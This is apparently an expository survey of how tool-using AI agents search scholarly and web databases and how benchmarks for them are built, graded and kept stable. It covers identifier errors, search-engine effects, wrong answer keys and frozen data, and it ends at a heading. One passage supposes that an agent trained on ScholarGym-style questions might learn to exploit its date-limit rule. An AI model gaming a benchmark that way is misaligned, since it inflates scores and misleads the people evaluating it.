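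OpenAlex assigns a paper to a special "NULL author" when the author's name is missing, or is too short or too long to identify anyone reliably. It does the same with papers by people who ask it to remove their profiles. The NULL author has an ordinary-looking identifier, A9999999999. An agent that copied it from a paper's author list and asked for the author's other works would get papers by many unrelated people.

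### Names in two scripts

"清华大学" and "Tsinghua University" refer to the same institution but share no characters, so comparing them by edit distance, shared words or letter pairs can't match them. A search can connect the names only if the record lists both as aliases, the software translates or transliterates one of them, or an embedding model gives them similar vectors.

Transliteration also removes distinctions between names. In Chinese, the *ReAct* author Shunyu Yao is 姚顺雨, and the Google DeepMind researcher Shunyu Yao is 姚顺宇. The last characters, which mean "rain" and "universe", are both written "yu" in Latin letters. An agent that searched with the Chinese characters could tell the two people apart. But the Chinese names are only one edit apart, like "Jon Smith" and "John Smith", so a search engine that allowed one typo might mix them up again.

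The choice of language may matter a lot in *AISE-Bench*, whose questions come from users of a Chinese service. By default, Zhang and colleagues' planning prompt has the model use English keywords and sort results by citations. This may suit papers in international journals, but it could easily miss a scholar whose record is mostly in Chinese, and that failure would be partly due to the prompt.

### Empty lists and convincing mistakes

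One *AISE-Bench* question asks for scholars in mainland China who work on gender studies. The gold answer names five, including Jin Xiaoyi of Xi'an Jiaotong University and Tong Xin of Peking University. DeepSeek-V3.2, using the benchmark's own workflow, got an empty list of authors. It answered that it had found nobody, that the database might lack such records, or that the search might have been too narrow, and it suggested relaxing the "interest" field.

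The database had suitable records, since the annotators built their answer from them. Several of the five scholars have more specific interests, such as "gender imbalance" and "gender norms", so a search for "gender" might have found more of them than a search for "gender studies". The author search also has no country field, so an agent would have to find people by interest and then check where they work.

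The model suggested a better search but didn't try it, perhaps because the workflow gave it no opportunity to search again. The workflow plans its calls in advance, and its final prompt requires an answer based strictly on what those calls returned. The same model might have run the better search in a step-by-step scaffold.

A step-by-step agent can also fail to recover. In a sample of 50 failed HotpotQA episodes, Yao and colleagues attributed 23% to useless searches, 47% to faulty reasoning, and 29% to answers that were right but worded differently from the gold answer. (None of these percentages is a whole number of episodes out of 50, so the sample size was probably slightly different.) With a sample this small, the true share of search failures could be anywhere from about 14% to 36%. The categories also overlap. If an agent gets a useless result and then repeats the same search, the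 episode is counted as a reasoning failure, so poor search may contribute to more failures than the search category includes.

Partial results are harder to spot than empty ones. Bai, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as Files*, describe an agent that had to find papers about improving data quality by researchers at the University of the Balearic Islands. The agent had the right university and made a valid call for the university's neighbours in the graph, but the call returned only 20 of its 66 researchers. The agent checked papers by some of those 20 and never found the right one.

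The hardest failure to notice is a wrong identifier, because every later call that uses it works normally. OpenAlex's documentation contains an accidental example. To show how to find an author's papers, it searches for Heather Piwowar, gives her identifier as A5023888391 and uses that identifier in the next request. Further down, the same page shows the identifier as belonging to Jason Priem. Anyone who copied the second request would get a valid list of Priem's papers, and many would also have Piwowar's name on them because the two have written papers together.

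Such errors add up when a question contains several names. If an agent matches each name correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will match all three names in a question correctly only 73% of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). Perfect exact calls can't improve on that unless their results lead the agent to recheck a match.

The agent can make some checks with little effort. It can take the identifier from the author list of a known paper, as in the question about the first author's school, or compare the name and employer in a profile with those in the question. A changed identifier may mean only that OpenAlex has merged two records. OpenAlex's *Get Singleton* explains that nothing else in the response reveals the merger.

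### The same agent with a different search engine

The best way to measure how much a score depends on the search engine is to change only the engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) made this possible for questions about web pages. It pairs 830 difficult questions from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Human annotators checked that the collection contained the evidence for every answer. The researchers ran the same models with BM25 and with an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

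| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

Every model scored higher with embeddings than with BM25, and the lower-scoring ones improved most in relative terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 and both Claude models with BM25 but fell behind all three with embeddings. Giving every model the same search engine makes a comparison fairer, but the result may hold only for that engine.

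Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents directly, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Most of its failures when it had to search therefore came from not finding the evidence. The search engine may not have caused them all, because the model also has to write good queries and keep searching. Qwen3-32B scored 83% with the evidence and 10% with the embedding search, but it averaged fewer than one search per question, too few for any search engine to help much.

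In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested two agents with five search engines on the same questions and found that the advantage of embeddings over BM25 depended on the settings. With gpt-oss-20b and whole documents, BM25 did worst, at 25.9%, against 42.1% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. When they split the documents into passages of at most 250 words, BM25 did best, at 57.2%, and the embedding model scored 41.7%.

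The main reason seems to be the penalty for long documents. Both teams had used BM25 with k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4. With those settings, a page five times the average length that contains a word five times scores 29% more for that word than an average page that contains it once. With b = 1, the two pages score the same. When Meng and colleagues changed the settings to k1 = 10 and b = 1, the same agent's accuracy on whole documents rose from 25.9% to 50.6%. They chose these values using the test questions, so the gain is probably overstated.

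BM25 also suits the way agents write queries. One query from gpt-oss-20b was `"90+7" attendance 61700`, a string of keywords with a phrase in quotation marks. Many embedding models learned from ordinary questions. When Meng and colleagues had a language model rewrite the agents' queries as questions, the neural search engines did significantly better.

Adding a *re-ranker*, a second model that re-sorts the first results, raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b with BM25 to 68.9%. This is almost as high as the score that GPT-5, a far larger model, achieved with embeddings in the earlier study. But even with the same search engine and documents, gpt-oss-20b scored 34.6% in the earlier study and 42.1% in the later one. Meng and colleagues attribute this increase to a newer version of the software that runs the model. Differences of a few points between studies may therefore be unrelated to search.

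How well newer models perform still depends on how they search. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, replaced the embedding search with command-line tools that let the agent look for exact strings in the document files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 69.0% to 80.0%, and the cost fell by 29%. The agent often did better even when the embedding search had already found the right documents, because it could search inside them for the lines it needed. Finding more of the right documents was not the main reason for the improvement. The experiment changed how the agent read documents as well as how it searched for them.

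The size of the collection also matters. *CORE* (2026) introduces a search scaffold and compares it with an existing one, OpenResearcher, using the same models. With GPT-5.4, the new scaffold led by 3.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus and by 12.3 points on a version with 553 million documents. A test on a small collection can therefore understate the difference between two search methods in a large database. A larger collection can also hurt one method and help another. When Chen and colleagues expanded theirs almost a hundredfold, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with embeddings but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25, perhaps because the larger collection let BM25 better estimate which words are rare.

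These experiments all used text collections, which give the agent no identifiers or relations to follow. Bai and colleagues tested a setting closer to a scholarly database. They gave GPT-6-Luna either search and record retrieval alone or those tools plus others that follow links in a knowledge graph. The agent put a correct record first for 47.7% of questions without the graph tools and 72.8% with them. Even a good search engine can't replace links when a question is about how records are connected. On a graph of papers and authors, the graph tools raised the score from 48.5% to 87.6%, while on a graph of shopping products the difference was only about one point.

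An agent may add very little to a search engine when the task is only to find a paper. *Paper Circle* (Kumar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared several agents with search engines used on their own. The best agents found the right paper for 80% of 50 queries and plain BM25 found it for 78%, a difference of one query. Most of the other agents did worse than BM25. At least some of the queries borrowed phrases from the target paper's title, keywords or abstract, which makes keyword search look better than it would with users who remember a paper only vaguely.

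## Writing the questions and the answer key

Whoever writes a question set has to decide which records to ask about, how much the wording hints at the answer, as it does in some *Paper Circle* queries, and which answer counts as correct. ToolQA's questions are templates that a program fills in from a database. SoAyBench's questions start from possible sequences of API calls, and AISE-Bench's start from queries people typed into a search box.

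### Templates filled from a database

Zhuang and colleagues wrote ToolQA's questions from templates that ChatGPT proposed. People kept only the templates whose questions needed the data and could be answered with it. This was a compromise between relying on human experts, who write good questions but slowly, and relying on a language model, which is faster but writes some questions that have no answer in the data and others that a model can answer from memory.

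One template is "Did the flight from {Origin} to {Dest} on {Date} get canceled or diverted?" A program fills the gaps with values from the flight table, such as Los Angeles, Chicago Midway and January 9, 2022. To get the answer, it runs a *tool chain* written for that template, which loads the table, filters it by those three values and reads the result. Because the program filled in the values itself, it doesn't have to interpret the English. Zhuang and colleagues produced 800 easy questions, 700 from 55 templates and the rest from a set of school maths problems, and 730 hard questions from another 62 templates. Most easy questions need one fact, while the hard ones need averages, counts or comparisons across many records.

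This method guarantees that the data contains an answer and that at least one sequence of tools reaches it, but not that the English question matches what the program computes. The flight template works only if a single flight flew that route that day, but busy routes have several. One template for Yelp, a business review site, asks for the postal code of a business "in the area with postal code" and then gives the code, so the question contains its own answer.

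A test built from templates also covers less than its number of questions suggests. All 100 easy questions about the machine-learning papers in SciREX come from one template, so they test much the same skill. At least three of the worked examples in the agents' prompt closely follow templates from the test, with different values filled in. One of them follows the SciREX template, but it didn't help much, since the step-by-step agents answered only 2% or 3% of the easy SciREX questions correctly.

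### Paths through the graph of calls

Wang and colleagues worked in the other direction, from the calls to the question. They walked through the API graph and collected 16 sequences of calls. A sequence alone doesn't determine a question, because the path from a paper to its author's profile could lead to an email address, an employer or a school. They therefore combined each sequence S with one choice of input for the first call, i_1, and one choice of output from the last call, o_J:

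`C = (i_1, S, o_J)`

The table follows one combination through the remaining steps.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose a path | `searchPublication → getPublication → getPersonBasicInfo` |
| Choose the input and output | A paper's title goes in, and education comes out |
| ChatGPT writes a template | "Which school did the first author of XXXX graduate from?" |
| ChatGPT rewords it | Three new versions of the question |
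| A program fills the gap | A real title replaces XXXX, and the education stored in AMiner becomes the gold answer |
| ChatGPT writes code for the path | The question stays only if the code's output equals the gold answer |

Forty-four templates produced 3,960 triplets, each with a question, a path and a program. Experts checked and corrected 792 of these, an average of 18 per template, to make the test set. The rest serve as training data and examples.

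The last step in the table catches programs that don't work, but it can't catch a badly worded question, because the code and the gold answer both come from the combination and not from the English. For example, one template asks how often a scholar's "representative work" has been cited. The path fetches the scholar's papers with their citation counts, so the gold answer is presumably the count for the most cited paper, but the scholar might choose a different one. The rewordings may also add less variety than their number suggests. One rewording example in the published prompt gives the same Chinese sentence three times.

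When several paths lead to the same answer, Wang and colleagues prefer the one with the fewest calls. For example, an agent can read the year of a scholar's representative work in the output of `getPersonPubs`. It would learn nothing new by also calling `getPublication` and `searchPublication`. The rule is sensible for efficiency, but it excludes calls made only to check something. An agent that fetches a profile to rule out a namesake therefore departs from the gold path.

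A model can also learn the templates. Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama on the other four-fifths of the triplets, which come from the same templates as the test. It scored 93 out of 100, while GPT-4, a much stronger model given only a prompt with examples, scored 87. The small model had clearly learned to answer this kind of question, but it is much less certain that it could answer a question that fits none of the 44 templates.

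Wang and colleagues examined this problem using 52 questions from the logs of their online system. They found a "noticeable gap" between these and the templated questions. Most of the users' questions needed no more than two calls, whereas almost a third of SoAyBench's need three. Some users asked for a comparison of two scholars. The procedure in the table couldn't have produced these questions because they have no single correct answer.

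### Questions that people actually asked

Zhang and colleagues built AISE-Bench from AMiner's search logs. They first removed queries that were very short, very long or corrupted, then labelled the rest by topic, difficulty and whether some combination of the nine calls could answer them. Only queries that the calls could answer could enter the benchmark.

That filter is necessary for a gold path to exist, but it means the questions represent only the part of what AMiner's users want to know that the nine calls can provide. An agent in a real search service would also receive queries that its tools can't answer, and would have to recognise them.

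For each remaining query, an automatic workflow drafted a plan of calls and an answer. If the plan ran successfully, an annotator reviewed it and could edit it. If not, the annotator wrote the plan by hand, choosing the calls and their arguments. At least one expert then reviewed the result, including the inputs and outputs of every call. The annotators worked on more than 6,000 candidates, and 1,133 passed. Two reviewers checked 250 of these, and the 150 test questions come from that group.

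Zhang and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to each item needing a working path, valid arguments, a written answer and correct links. This is plausible, but the items that pass are unlikely to be a random selection. Questions with a clear answer and a straightforward path should pass more often than vague ones, so the benchmark's questions are probably clearer and more straightforward than the queries it started from.

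The reviewers' agreement on 356 complex examples was 0.66. Zhang and colleagues call this reliable but don't name the statistic. A score of 0.66 is respectable if it is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. But if it is the share of examples on which reviewers agreed, they disagreed on about a third of them.

A more serious concern is that the workflow that drafted the gold plans is also one of the systems tested. People who edit a draft tend to leave acceptable parts alone, even when they would have written them differently themselves. The gold paths may therefore resemble the paths the workflow tends to produce.

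The results are consistent with this suspicion but don't prove it. With Gemini 3 Pro, the workflow's plans were the closest of any system's to the gold plans, differing by about 1.3 edits on average. Yet all four other tool-using agents running on Gemini 3 Pro gave higher-rated answers. But the plans of two other systems were almost as close, and the same workflow with GPT-5.2 produced the most distant plans of all. To measure the bias directly, annotators could write some gold paths without seeing a draft.

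### Chains and branches

The question about a first author's school is a *chain*, because each call needs the result of the previous one. Other questions *branch*. For example, one ToolQA template requires an agent to count the collaborators that two scholars have in common, so the agent has to fetch two lists separately and then combine them. An agent that handles chains perfectly could still forget to fetch one of the lists.

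*The Amazing Agent Race* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined six benchmarks for agents that use tools and found that 55% to 100% of the questions in each were simple chains.

| Benchmark | Share of chains |
|---|---|
| ToolBench | 100% |
| ToolHop | 100% |
| GAIA | 100% |
| TaskBench | 94% |
| T-Eval | 62% |
| NESTFUL | 55% |

The figure for GAIA is less reliable than the others because GAIA has no structured record of the correct calls. Kim and colleagues had only the number of steps that annotators reported, and they treated those steps as a chain. None of the six is a scholarly benchmark, but SoAyBench, which is one, would also score 100% because its gold paths are sequences by definition. AISE-Bench's plans can branch, as does the rocket-engine question in AgentBench, where the agent intersects two sets of engines.

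Kim and colleagues generated 800 chain questions and 600 branching questions for their own benchmark. A program starts from a popular Wikipedia page, follows links to others and adds steps that use tools. For branching questions, it also adds forks. One branch might look up a place's elevation while another counts nearby points of interest, and a later step combines the two numbers. The program runs the whole route to get the answer, which is always a single digit. A language model then turns the route into clues without naming any Wikipedia page. The question stays in the benchmark only if the clues match the route well enough and lead to the same digit.

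The share of required pages that agents visited was 13 to 18 percentage points lower on branching questions than on chains, but agents used the tools about as well. Kim and colleagues conclude that branches make the right pages harder to find but don't confuse agents that reach them. The branching questions are also longer, though, averaging 22 steps against 15 for chains, and length alone could explain the drop.

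Another of their results suggests that combining branches is hard in itself. In episodes where GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed at least 80% of both the page visits and the tool steps, it correctly answered 50% of the chains but only 32% of the branching questions. The 32% figure comes from just 60 episodes.

*AgentEscapeBench* (2026) generates branching puzzles with a program that builds each one backwards from the goal, then runs it forwards to compute the answer. At least one person also solved each puzzle. A human solution is better evidence that a puzzle can be solved than a successful run of the program, because the person had only the wording to work from.

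A question can be hard even if answering it takes few steps. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes training questions built from Wikipedia, distinguishes questions that follow a long chain of entities from questions about one entity that meets several vague conditions. "Who in mainland China works on gender studies?" needs few calls, but the agent has to work out what to search for, so the number of steps in the gold path would understate its difficulty.

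### How often the key is wrong

Kim and colleagues open with an example that shows how an answer key can be wrong. To answer "What is the elevation difference between the birthplaces of Apple's founders?", they give the birthplaces as San Francisco and Green Bay, look up both elevations and get a difference of 161 metres. But Steve Wozniak was born in San Jose, and Apple had a third founder, Ronald Wayne. Every call in the example works, so rerunning them would not reveal either error.

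Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, manually checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 knowledge-graph question sets. On average, they judged only 57% correct. The table shows some of the sets.

| Question set | Where the questions came from | Sample | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Web search suggestions, with answers from annotators | 100 | 52% |
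| CWQ | Generated extensions of WebQSP, reworded by people | 300 | 49% |
| GrailQA | Generated queries, put into words by people | 60 | 30% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | Written by a language model from part of a graph | 60 | 45% |
| FreebaseQA | Trivia questions matched to Freebase | 60 | 99% |

With samples of 60, a figure near 50% could easily be 12 points too high or too low. The low percentages also partly reflect answers that were correct when written but are now out of date. WebQSP, for example, names Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, which was true until 2016. Other WebQSP answers were never right, such as "2005" for where Andy Murray started playing tennis.

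FreebaseQA is the cleanest set in the table, but GPT-4o answered 90% of its questions correctly without access to the graph, so they hardly test whether an agent can use it.

If a fifth of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, an agent that answers every question correctly will score about 80%. An agent can score higher only by giving the same wrong answers as the key. On such a benchmark, the difference between scores of 82% and 86% may reflect how often the agents match the key's errors more than how well they answer questions.

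More recent sets of generated questions still have many errors. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), experts found problems in roughly 20% to 25% of the questions that a program and a language model produced from a knowledge graph. Some problems came from wrong or outdated facts in the graph, some from facts the language model invented, and others from descriptions that fitted more than one entity.

A question can also be worded wrongly even when the facts behind it are right. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) gives examples from PathQuestion, whose graph has relations such as "children" and "spouse". Some of the questions ask for a "daughter" or a "husband" instead, which specifies a gender that the relation doesn't. A language model helped to find these cases, and the paper doesn't treat the number of flagged questions as an error rate.

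A correct answer in the key can be missing from the sources available to the system being tested. InfoSeek, a set of questions about images, takes its answers from Wikidata but tests systems on Wikipedia text. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) describes a question about the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial. The key has "10 foot", but the Wikipedia article provided as evidence doesn't give the elevation. A scholarly benchmark would have the same problem if its key came from AMiner and its agents searched OpenAlex.

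Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried to do better with KGQAGen. It starts from one entity in Wikidata and a sample of its neighbours. GPT-4.1 decides whether these facts are enough for a good question and, if not, which entities to explore next. Once there are enough, it writes the question, the answer and a database query that should return that answer. A program runs the query on Wikidata. If the results differ from the answer, a smaller model can revise the query up to three times, and the program discards the question if they still don't match. This left 10,787 of 15,451 questions. The researchers checked 300 of these and found 289 (96%) correct.

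Running the query catches many errors because it searches all of Wikidata, while the language model was given only a small sample. If the model left out a second correct answer, the query's results won't match the answer key. But the revision step changes the query, not the question, so the smaller model could add a condition that removes the second answer and makes the query match an incomplete key.

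People can write reliable questions too, if somebody else checks them. For *ListQA* (2026), 44 annotators wrote questions whose answers are lists, and a second person validated each one. A later audit found errors in 8 of 481 (1.7%), mostly because the question was ambiguous.

Generated answer keys can reach a similar standard when no answer comes from a language model's free text. *WorkSurface-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that search company data, follows this rule, and a program can re-run or recheck every answer. Three people reviewed 200 of its questions and, by majority vote, found no errors. How thoroughly a key is checked seems to matter more than whether a person or a program drafted it.

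### Several right answers, or none

An agent can be marked wrong for a correct answer if the key omits it. One Dynamic-KGQA question asks for an American actress known for a film in which she also starred. The key contains only Lindsay Lohan, so "Barbra Streisand" is marked wrong. ToolQA has a milder version of this problem. One template asks "Which {CATEGORY} business has the highest star rating in {CITY}, {STATE}?", and in a large city many businesses may share the top rating. If the key lists just one of ten equally good answers, an agent that picks one at random has a 10% chance of being marked correct. Another template asks when to schedule a meeting with somebody between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., which usually has more than one sensible answer.

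The simplest way to make sure a question has only one answer is to add a condition, such as asking for the business with the most reviews among those with the top rating. The question is then easy to mark but less natural. KGQAGen allows questions to have several answers, although about 85% of them have only one.

Complete lists are difficult to write. In AISE-Bench, the gold answer about gender studies lists five people as "some" of the scholars in the field. An agent that named five others could be correct and still match none of the names in the answer key.

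*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes an attempt to repair such lists. The researchers had noticed that some answers marked wrong were correct but missing from the key, while some answers in the key had no good evidence. They pooled the original answers with those from every system they tested and sorted them by hand into "match", "no match" and "debatable". Pooling finds many missing answers, but only those that at least one of the tested systems returned, so a new agent that finds another correct answer will still lose marks.

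A shared name can also make a question ambiguous, as with Shunyu Yao. WebQSP includes a question about what George Wilson does for a living, a name shared by several athletes, a character in *The Great Gatsby* and a comic strip character. A list of all their jobs would be a poor answer key, so the question writer needs to add an identifying detail or accept a request for clarification as correct.

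Other questions can't be answered from a database, such as "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" in WebQSP. ToolQA, SoAyBench and AISE-Bench all try to remove such questions before the test. This avoids unfair marks, but it also means that an agent can assume every question has an answer and loses little by guessing when its search fails.

For an AISE-Bench question about the history of missile guidance, the gold answer is that the papers in the database concentrate on modern theory and lack historical detail. PLAY2PROMPT instead gave a history that began in Germany during the Second World War, without academic sources. Zhang and colleagues present this as a failure because the agent relied on the model's general knowledge. A user who wanted the history might still have preferred PLAY2PROMPT's answer to the gold answer.

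To test whether agents recognise a missing answer, designers need to include questions that have none. A private copy of a database makes this fairly easy. They could delete the record that a question depends on, check that no other path leads to the same fact, and change the gold answer to "not in the database". They would also need to keep plenty of answerable questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported finding no gender-studies scholars when the database had several, and an agent prone to that mistake would score well on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. If a fifth of the questions have no answer, an agent that always answers "not in the database" scores 20%, so it makes sense to report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

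## Live, copied and frozen databases

If a live database changes after someone writes the answer key, an agent can lose marks for an answer that it looked up correctly on the day of the test. The same agent, with the same model and prompts, can therefore score differently a month later.

### What changes between two runs

Some changes to a live database make the answer key wrong, such as when a paper gains citations or a scholar moves to a new employer. Other changes leave the key correct but alter the route to the answer. If OpenAlex merges two author records, an identifier in the gold path may no longer match the one a search returns. If a search engine ranks results partly by citation count, their order changes as the counts rise, and an agent that always takes the first result may pick a different person. *ParaTool* (2026) lists three more problems with online APIs: outages, rate limits,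 and changes in response format.

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of public APIs, by rerunning four agents with the original settings months after ToolBench's release. ToolLLaMA, in the table below, is a Llama model trained to use tools.

| Agent | Published pass rate | Pass rate on rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one chain of steps | 41.5% | 35.2% |
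| GPT-3.5, with backtracking | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA, one chain of steps | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, with backtracking | 57.0% | 34.0% |

The APIs may not explain all of these drops. Guo and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 agent three times in a row, and the pass rates ranged from 31.5% to 37.5% without backtracking and from 46.5% to 55.0% with it. The rates varied partly because ToolBench's grader is an unreliable language model. The two GPT-3.5 drops, of 6.3 points and 1.3 points, could therefore be mostly chance, but ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop is far larger than either range.

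Guo and colleagues also called 16,464 of the APIs and found that only 44.4% worked. Almost half of the failures came from errors in ToolBench's processing of the API documentation, which they then fixed, so this figure overstates the decay. About 30% of the APIs failed for other reasons, mostly connection problems (including time-outs and rate limits) and refused authorisation.

### Testing on the live service

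A live service gives the agent what a real user would get, including the full database, entries that share a name, and occasional outages. The test's designers control only the questions, the answer key and which API calls the agent can make. Yao and colleagues tested their agent on live Wikipedia with HotpotQA questions, whose answers other researchers had written earlier. Edits made to Wikipedia after those answers were written could make a page contradict the answer key.

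AISE-Bench depends on two live services, AMiner and Google Scholar. Zhang and colleagues publish the gold trajectories, which helps explain a mismatch afterwards, but a new agent still searches the current records. Their workflow retries failed requests with *exponential backoff*, waiting longer after each failure so that many programs retrying at once don't overload the service.

Unreliable services put agents that make many calls at a disadvantage. If 3% of calls fail for reasons unrelated to the agent and are not retried, a plan with three calls runs without error 91% of the time, and a plan with ten calls only 74%. In AISE-Bench, the share of episodes in which every step ran without error ranged from 62% to 99% across systems. GPT-5.2 had the lowest share, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its overly long plans.

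### Copying the service

Wang and colleagues decided that academic data changes too quickly for a fixed answer key to work on the live AMiner. They took a subset of the database as it stood on 23 September 2023, with more than 66,000 people, papers and other entities, and built a copy of the API on top of it. Repeating a call with the same arguments now always returns the same result. The gold answers also come from this copy, so they always match the database. This is the cleanest solution for questions with one exact answer.

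The main drawback of SoAyBench's copy of AMiner is its small size. In a full-sized index, a search for a common name may return hundreds of people, but a copy with 66,000 entities probably contains few people who share a name, so the first result is much more likely to be the right person. SoAyBench can test whether an agent makes its calls in the right order, but its results are weak evidence of how well the agent would find people in the full AMiner.

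The copy also becomes outdated as newer models are released. A scholar's "current" employer in SoAyBench is the one AMiner listed in September 2023, so a model trained on more recent data could be marked wrong for correctly naming a later employer. Even with frozen data, a bad connection can lower a score, because Wang and colleagues try a failed request up to three times and then count it as an execution error. They do this to test how stable each system would be in real use.

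### Building a fixed collection

Researchers can also collect papers and write their own search software instead of copying a service. *ScholarGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) merges the papers from two existing datasets into a collection of 570,000. Each of its 2,536 questions asks for papers on a research topic and comes with a list of correct ones, 2.3 on average. The collection and the search software are both fixed, so the same query returns the same papers in the same order.

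Shen and colleagues gave each model up to five rounds of searching on a set of 200 questions. They measured *recall*, the share of the correct papers that the model selected, *precision*, the share of its selected papers that were correct, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. GPT-5.2 had the best F1, 0.447, with a recall of 0.837 and a precision of 0.305. Gemini 3 Pro selected more of the correct papers (a recall of 0.950) but also more wrong ones, so its F1 was lower, at 0.329. Searching in rounds raised Qwen3-30B's F1 to 0.285, from 0.098 when the software submitted the original question as one query.

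A fixed collection makes it easier to tell where an agent went wrong. Gemini's searches returned 95.8% of the correct papers, and the model kept nearly all of them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, used extended thinking and found 58.0% but kept only 45.8%, so it dropped some correct papers that its searches had found. Researchers can make the same calculation on a live service, but a poor result there might also come from a change in the search engine.

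The best F1 on a second set of 100 questions was 0.087. The score is low partly because Shen and colleagues chose questions on which every tested model did badly.

ScholarGym's date limits may reveal part of the answer to some questions. When a question had no date limit of its own, Shen and colleagues used the publication date of the newest correct paper. An agent that knew this rule could search for papers published on exactly that date. The tested models showed no sign of doing this, but an agent trained on many such questions might learn to.

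ScholarGym's search results contain titles, abstracts, dates and identifiers, so it can't test questions about people or their employers. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the links between records. Its environment, ScholarBase, holds papers from the preprint server arXiv, taken from a snapshot of Semantic Scholar's data. Agents can search it, match a title, fetch a record, and follow citations in both directions.

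ScholarQuest's 1,111 computer-science questions often have dozens of correct papers, and no system found most of them. The best, PaperScout, had 31.2% of the correct papers among its first 100 results and 35.2% in its full list. A single search combining keywords and embeddings had 21.2% among its first 100. PaperScout did much better on questions about a method (40.8%) than on questions that set limits on the topic (18.2%). Pan and colleagues also ran several large models in a shared scaffold on 100 human-reviewed questions. Models that used more tokens didn't consistently find more papers.

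Although ScholarBase is frozen, the answer key came from live searches. Pan and colleagues gathered candidate papers through Google, arXiv and Semantic Scholar, followed citations from the best ones, and had language models judge the results. If a correct paper is missing from ScholarBase, no agent can find it. Pan and colleagues also compared their systems with the live Google Scholar, whose first 100 results included only 8.2% of the correct papers. A rerun of that search could give a different figure even if ScholarBase stays the same.

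### Hiding later papers

A third approach keeps a very large index, which is more realistic than a small collection, and hides whatever is too new. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for the literature tasks in its suite of more than 2,400 research problems. According to Ai2, which built the suite, the index covers more than 225 million papers and 80 million authors.

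The tools look like ordinary search calls, but each task sets a latest date for their results. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (2025) gives the general form the name *date-controlled tool*. If R(q) is the set of papers that match a query q, and T is the date limit, the agent can see only

`R_T(q) = { r ∈ R(q) : date(r) < T }`

AstaBench's search tool hides papers dated on or after 1 June 2025 in the main paper-finding task, and on or after 17 October 2024 for the biology questions. Without this limit, an agent could find a correct paper from 2026 and lose marks because the answer key predates it. In another task, which asks for a table comparing certain papers, the tool searches only those papers.

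A date filter doesn't restore the rest of the database to its earlier state. If somebody corrects the author list of a 2020 paper, the agent gets the corrected list. If the index adds a missing 2020 paper next year, that paper passes the filter too.

Papers hidden from the agent can still affect the ranking of those it sees. BM25 gives rare words more weight, and a search engine may calculate rarity over the whole index. Suppose 100 of a million papers contain "agentic" at the date limit, and the index later grows to 1.2 million papers, 10,000 of which contain it. The word's weight falls from 9.2 to 4.8, which may change the order of the older papers. Whether this happens in Asta depends on how its search engine works.

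Agents can also bypass the filter by using their own search tools. AstaBench allows this but labels agents by the tools they use. "Standard" agents use only the supplied tools, "custom interface" agents reach the same date-limited papers through a different interface, and "fully custom" agents, such as OpenAI Deep Research, use other sources. The labels help to explain differences in scores. On the paper-finding task, a ReAct agent with GPT-5 and the standard tools scored 26.4, while Asta Paper Finder, which has a custom interface, scored 39.7. Both searched the same date-limited papers, so access to newer papers can't explain the difference.

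### Stored and simulated responses

Guo and colleagues built a server for ToolBench that sits between the agent and the APIs. It first checks a cache of about 165,000 responses for the same call with the same arguments. If it finds no match, it tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response based on the API's documentation and up to five real examples. The server stores each new response for the next identical call.

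This protects a benchmark well against outages. When Guo and colleagues made half of the working tools unavailable, the score of GPT-4 with backtracking barely changed, from 69.7% to 69.9%. How often an agent needs the simulator depends on how closely its calls resemble earlier ones. The cache already held about 97% of the calls made by agents whose past runs had helped to fill it, and between 76% and 91% of those made by newer models. But an earlier version of the cache, with 92% as many responses, covered only about 35% of the same agents' calls. The roughly 14,000 responses added after that probably came from runs very like the ones tested, so an agent that makes different calls might need the simulator far more often.

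Simulation is a poor choice for questions of fact. Guo and colleagues require only that a simulated response be reasonable, so a weather call may return any plausible temperature, but an invented citation count would be useless. They also prompt GPT-4 Turbo to report no errors and to give practical content, so a search for a scholar who doesn't exist would probably return a convincing profile instead of an empty list. The prompt doesn't include the agent's earlier calls, so that profile might not match the simulated list of the scholar's papers.

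The simulator can also change when OpenAI updates GPT-4 Turbo. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) replaces GPT-4 Turbo with a model trained on recorded API calls. Researchers should be able to keep this model unchanged, but it still generates the facts. Simulation makes more sense when the facts matter less, as in *Notation Matters* (2026), which uses the server to compare the formats in which agents write their calls.

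### One question, a year later

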